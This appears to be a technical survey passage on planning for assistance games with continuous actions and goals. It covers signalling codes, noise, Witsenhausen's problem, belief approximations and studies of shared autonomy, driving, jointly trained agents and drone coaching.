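Finding the human's best action becomes an optimisation problem inside every planning step. With 1,000 sampled states and 100 sampled goals, the planner has to solve 100,000 such problems to evaluate one plan. Most optimisation methods improve an initial guess in steps and can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The planner then underestimates the reward the human can get and may discard a good plan. This is especially likely when she has to signal her goal. Suppose the assistant changes its behaviour only if she moves a lever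 by more than 5 centimetres. Smaller movements take effort and change nothing, so a search that starts from no movement never finds the signal.

### A code that costs almost nothing

Continuous actions also expose a defect in the exact solution. Suppose the human wants a lamp at position θ along a wall, where θ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. She moves a lever by u, which adds a penalty of u². The assistant sees the lever and puts the lamp at position a, which adds a penalty of (a − θ)². If she never moves the lever, the assistant's best choice is a = 0, and the average total penalty is 1.

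If the assistant sees her movement exactly, she can move the lever by θ/1,000. The assistant multiplies this by 1,000 and puts the lamp in the right place, at an average cost of one millionth. Moving the lever by θ/10,000 lowers the cost further. No pair of strategies is optimal, because the players can always reduce the cost by making the movement smaller, but at zero movement the cost jumps back to 1.

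She needs only one lever, however many numbers describe the goal. For example, she can convey the pair 0.12 and 0.34 by alternating their digits and moving the lever by 0.1324, then shrinking that movement as before. She could also encode the numbers in the last digits of a movement she had to make anyway.

No person could do this, and the result depends entirely on both using the same code. If she moves the lever by θ/500 while the assistant still multiplies by 1,000, the lamp ends up at 2θ and the average cost is back to about 1. If her hand trembles with a standard deviation of 0.01, the assistant's error has a standard deviation of 10, so the average cost is about 100, far worse than if the assistant had ignored her.

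Lazarski and Fisac make a milder version of this idealisation by assuming perfectly rational teaching. But with finite actions, the human can convey no more goals per step than she has actions. Replacing the lever with a coarse grid of positions imposes the same limit, though it disappears as the grid becomes finer. If the computed reward keeps rising with the resolution of the human's actions, the planner may be finding better ways to encode the goal in those actions rather than better ways to help.

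### What noise changes

Noise makes small signals unreliable, so the human has to weigh effort against clarity. Suppose the assistant sees u plus normally distributed noise with variance s², and she uses a linear code, u = kθ. The assistant's best estimate of θ is then k/(k² + s²) times its reading, and the average total cost is

k² + s²/(k² + s²).

The first term is her effort and the second is the assistant's remaining error. For s below 1, the cost is lowest when k² = s − s², where it equals 2s − s².

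| Noise s | Best k | Effort | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At s = 0.1, she moves the lever by 0.3θ and the assistant multiplies its reading by 3. A standard result of information theory implies that no other code does better in this example.

The designer needs a roughly correct estimate of the noise, and overestimating it is much safer than underestimating it. If both players use the code for s = 0.01 but the noise is really 0.1, the loss is 1.00, so the signal doesn't help. If they use the code for 0.1 but the noise is really 0.01, the loss is about 0.10, which is five times the optimum but still far below 1. A designer can measure the noise by asking people to repeat the same movement and recording how much the sensor readings vary.

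The person and the assistant still need to agree on a code when there is noise. Moving the lever the other way, by −0.3θ, works equally well if the assistant expects it. If the assistant doesn't expect it, the average cost at s = 0.1 is 3.79.

In a game with more than one round, noise also violates the condition of full observation, unless the human sees the assistant's reading too.

### When linear codes fail

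The lever only carries a message. Often the human's action also changes what the assistant has to deal with, and then even simple problems become hard. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen gave the classic example in 1968.

In a version with a tray, the human sees the tray's starting position on a long counter, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. She can slide the tray by u, for a penalty of 0.04u². The assistant then observes the new position with noise of variance 1 and reaches for the tray, and the squared error of its reach is added to the penalty. The dynamics are linear, the penalties are quadratic, and the starting position and noise are Gaussian, so linear rules would be optimal if a single controller made both moves and remembered every observation.

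With two players, the best pair of linear rules has a cost of about 0.96. The human can either leave the tray almost where it is, in which case nearly all the cost comes from the assistant's error, or push it almost to the middle, in which case nearly all the cost comes from her effort.

She does better by sliding the tray to the nearer of two marks on the counter, at −5 and 5. The average cost of moving the tray is then 0.40. The marks are ten standard deviations of noise apart, so the assistant almost never confuses them and its error is close to zero. The total cost is less than half that of the best linear rules. Later researchers reduced the total to about 0.17 by using more marks.

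Witsenhausen proved that this problem has an optimal pair of rules and that no linear pair is optimal. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1986 that a discrete version is NP-complete. A planner limited to linear policies may therefore miss most of the benefit of signalling, but searching over all policies is computationally hard.

### Storing a belief about continuous goals

The simplest approximation is a grid. If someone may want a cup placed anywhere on a table one metre square, 10-centimetre squares give 100 possible goals and 1-centimetre squares give 10,000. The designer can then use any method for finite problems, including those that model a human who adapts to the assistant, but can't distinguish between positions within a square.

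Updating a belief about 100 possible goals with Bayes' rule is easy, but planning for every possible belief is hard. Even with probabilities rounded to whole percentages, there are about 5 × 10⁵⁸ possible beliefs. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, note that a fine enough grid of beliefs can approximate the exact solution to any accuracy, but the computation grows exponentially.

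The assistant can represent its belief with particles instead of a fixed grid. It samples goals from the prior, and after each human action it multiplies each goal's weight by the probability of that action given the goal. The weighted samples can represent a belief of any shape, including one with several peaks. POMCP, the simulation method that Malik and colleagues adapted, also represents beliefs with particles, which it takes from the hidden states in its earlier simulations.

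The sampled goals probably don't include the true one. If each action rules out half of the remaining goals, only about one of 1,000 particles remains after ten actions. Copying the remaining particles doesn't help, because the goal is fixed and the copies stay identical. The designer can shift each copy slightly, but this treats the goal as if it drifted over time.

The number of particles needed grows rapidly with the number of goal dimensions. If goals are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each dimension, it takes about 25 particles in two dimensions, and about ten million in ten, to expect one within 0.1 of a typical goal in every dimension.

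A Gaussian belief needs much less memory. It stores a mean and a covariance matrix, which together take 65 numbers for ten dimensions. If the human's action depends linearly on the goal, with slope m and normal noise of variance v, the update in one dimension is

1/new variance = 1/old variance + m²/v.

Hu and Fisac use the Laplace approximation to replace the Boltzmann distribution with a Gaussian centred on the human's best action. The curvature of her action values at that point sets the variance. For example, if moving x away from the best action lowers the value by 2x², the variance is 0.25.

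A single Gaussian has only one peak. If someone is equally likely to want a cup at −1 or a cup at 1, the Gaussian's mean is 0, where there is no cup. Hu and Fisac handle such cases by using several modes, each with its own Gaussian and probability. This works when the designer can list the modes in advance.

### Planning as if the goal will soon be known

Even with a compact belief, the assistant has to plan. One shortcut, which Lazarski and Fisac also use, is to assume that all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next step. The assistant computes the value of each action for each goal, as if it knew that goal, and averages these values over its belief. This method is called QMDP or hindsight optimisation.

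Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, apply this approximation to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The arm's positions and movements are continuous, but the goals are a finite set of objects, such as the bites of food on a plate. Javdani and colleagues note that people often choose from a continuum of goals, such as where to place an object. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) had already used the same approximation.

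The usual alternative was for the system to wait until it could confidently predict a single goal. In the feeding task, such a system helped only 31 per cent of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident. Averaging over goals lets the robot start earlier. If two pieces of food lie ahead, one to the left and one to the right, the robot can help by moving forward even if it considers them equally likely goals.

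To make the calculation fast, Javdani and colleagues assume that the person will stop steering after the current step and the robot will finish the task alone. With a simple penalty for distance, the value of each goal then has a closed formula, and the robot can update its help 50 times a second. The robot infers the goal only from the joystick, because if it also used the arm's path, it would treat its own movements towards a cup as evidence that the person wanted the cup.

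In the user studies, people reached their goals faster and with less joystick input using the new method than using the predict-first system. They preferred the new method for feeding but had no significant preference in a simpler grasping task. In a gift-wrapping task with a separate robot, the new method reduced the time people spent idle and the time they spent colliding with the robot, but results for total completion time were mixed.

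The method never gives up reward to gain information, because it assumes that it will know the goal by the next step whatever it does. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, a correct action earns a reward of 1, asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The planner assigns a value of 0.5 to guessing, 0.85 to asking and 0.95 to waiting, so it waits. If the human is waiting too, neither ever acts.

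Javdani and colleagues argue that this matters little when a person steers continuously, because the robot keeps receiving information anyway. Their model also assumes that the person ignores the robot's help, so it leaves out teaching.

### Acting in order to learn

In dual control, an idea from the 1960s, a controller chooses actions both to make progress and to reduce its uncertainty. Some methods add a bonus for information to the reward, but the designer then has to decide how large it should be. In Hu and Fisac's method, the planner instead calculates the value of information by simulating how each action would change its later beliefs and decisions.

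In one driving example, a robot car wants to overtake a car driven by a human. The human can be anywhere between attentive and distracted, and prefers either the left or the right lane. While the robot keeps its distance, attentive and distracted drivers behave almost identically. An attentive driver makes room if the robot starts to move in front of her.

The formula for Gaussian beliefs shows why this helps. Suppose the robot's belief about her attention has variance 1 and the noise in her driving has variance 0.25. If her action changes by only 0.1 per unit of attention, one observation reduces the variance of the belief to 0.96. If the robot's manoeuvre raises that slope to 1, one observation reduces the variance to 0.2.

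The planner builds a tree of possible futures from samples of the human's hidden characteristics and the noise. The tree branches at every step, so four samples per step would give 16 branches after two steps and 4,096 after six. Hu and Fisac therefore stop branching early. In one illustration, the robot's six-step plan accounts for learning only during the first two steps.

Each planner ran 100 simulated trials at each setting. The paper's method balanced safety and performance better than four alternatives, including one with a tuned bonus for information. Its collision rate stayed below 15 per cent even at the least cautious setting. In one trial, the robot overtook in 6 seconds, while a robot that didn't try to learn was still behind the human after 10 seconds because it never found out that she was willing to make room.

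Each planning step took 0.478 seconds on average with one human and 4.03 seconds with three, on a desktop computer. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.2 seconds, so this implementation was too slow to replan at every step in real time. All the humans were simulated.

The robot also minimises its own cost, so this is not a CIRL game. Hu and Fisac suggest that the method could be adapted to cooperative tasks. A designer would have to replace the robot's cost with the human's, which depends on her unknown goal, and include a human who teaches. The difference matters for safety because a robot that minimises its own cost may benefit at another driver's expense by crowding her to see how she reacts.

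### Training both players from images

Deep reinforcement learning can avoid explicit beliefs. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two neural networks together. One was given the goal and stood in for the human. The other was the assistant and had to infer the goal from its observations. Both received the same reward, and a person replaced the first network after training.

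In the main test, the two players had ten steps to collect either lemons or plums. The correct fruit earned 1 point and the wrong fruit lost 1. The assistant saw colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, but the underlying world was only a grid of 5 by 5 squares with ten pieces of fruit, five actions per player and two possible goals.

The networks learned to signal without instruction. When the informed player lost points for moving, it often hardly moved, and the assistant learned to infer the goal from that. In another experiment, the assistant moved into the informed player's view when it needed to know whether to collect an object. The informed player then stepped closer to the object only if the assistant should collect it.

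Ten people played 20 games with the assistant and 20 without it. They averaged 4.2 points with it and 3.8 alone, a significant improvement. The two networks averaged 4.6 together. Most of the gap between 4.2 and 4.6 came from the 12 per cent of games in which the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. Without those games, people playing with the assistant averaged 4.7.

These errors show the problem of private codes in practice. In one of the experiments without people, the two networks always made their first move in the same direction, but the direction differed between training runs. As a result, a network from one run worked less well with a network from another. Woodward and colleagues suggested training each assistant with a population of partners. A designer can also test for private codes by pairing the assistant with partners from other training runs. If the reward falls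 sharply, the assistant was relying on a code that new users won't know.

Training was also unreliable. With images as input, the simpler of two methods failed in 75 per cent of runs and the better one in 64 per cent.

### Coaching a drone pilot

A more recent system works with a much more demanding physical task. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, train a coach for people who are learning to race a drone in a simulator. The coach mixes the learner's commands with those of an expert program:

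executed command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command.

It sets a separate λ between 0 and 1 for roll and for yaw, based on 17 numbers describing the drone's motion and position and one describing the learner's skill.

Wang and colleagues considered treating this as an assistance game but concluded that the players don't share a reward. The learner wants to fly well now, with as much help as possible, while the coach wants her to fly well later on her own. An assistant that maximised her current reward could leave her dependent on its help.

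Fixing a model of the learner and of how her skill changes after successes and failures makes training possible. It turns the game into a single-agent problem, much as in an assistance POMDP. The coach trains in 4,096 parallel simulations, where it has access to the learner's true skill. With real people, it estimates their skill from how quickly they fly from one gate to the next.

The study had 33 participants, 11 for each of three coaches. After about 40 minutes of training, lap times had fallen by an average of 27.9 per cent with the new coach (p = 0.005), and by 11.3 and 6.2 per cent with the other two, neither of which was a significant change. A significant change in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ, and the direct comparisons between coaches, for lap times and for failures, had p-values between 0.09 and 0.16. The study therefore gives good evidence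 that people improved with the new coach, but only weak evidence that it was better than the other two.

### Which parts are actually continuous

A system can have continuous movements and still choose from a short list of goals:

| System | Continuous parts | Finite parts | Whose reward the system pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javdani and colleagues | Arm positions and movements | Goals | The user's |
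| Hu and Fisac | Vehicle motion; two hidden numbers per human in each mode | Modes, such as the preferred lane | The robot's own |
| Woodward and colleagues | None, although the input is an image | Positions, actions and two goals | Shared |
| Wang and colleagues | Drone motion and two mixing weights | Skill levels | The learner's future skill |

The drone coach has the largest continuous input reported in these papers, apart from the images of a grid. However, its hidden quantity is a skill level from a finite set, and its task is not an assistance game. Hu and Fisac come closest to a continuous goal space, with two hidden numbers for each of up to three humans. But those numbers mostly describe how someone drives, such as how distracted she is, while the lane she wants is one of two options.

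None of the four systems combines continuous states, actions and goals with a shared reward and a human who adapts to the assistant. The lever example has all of these except continuous states, but it is limited to one dimension and a single exchange.
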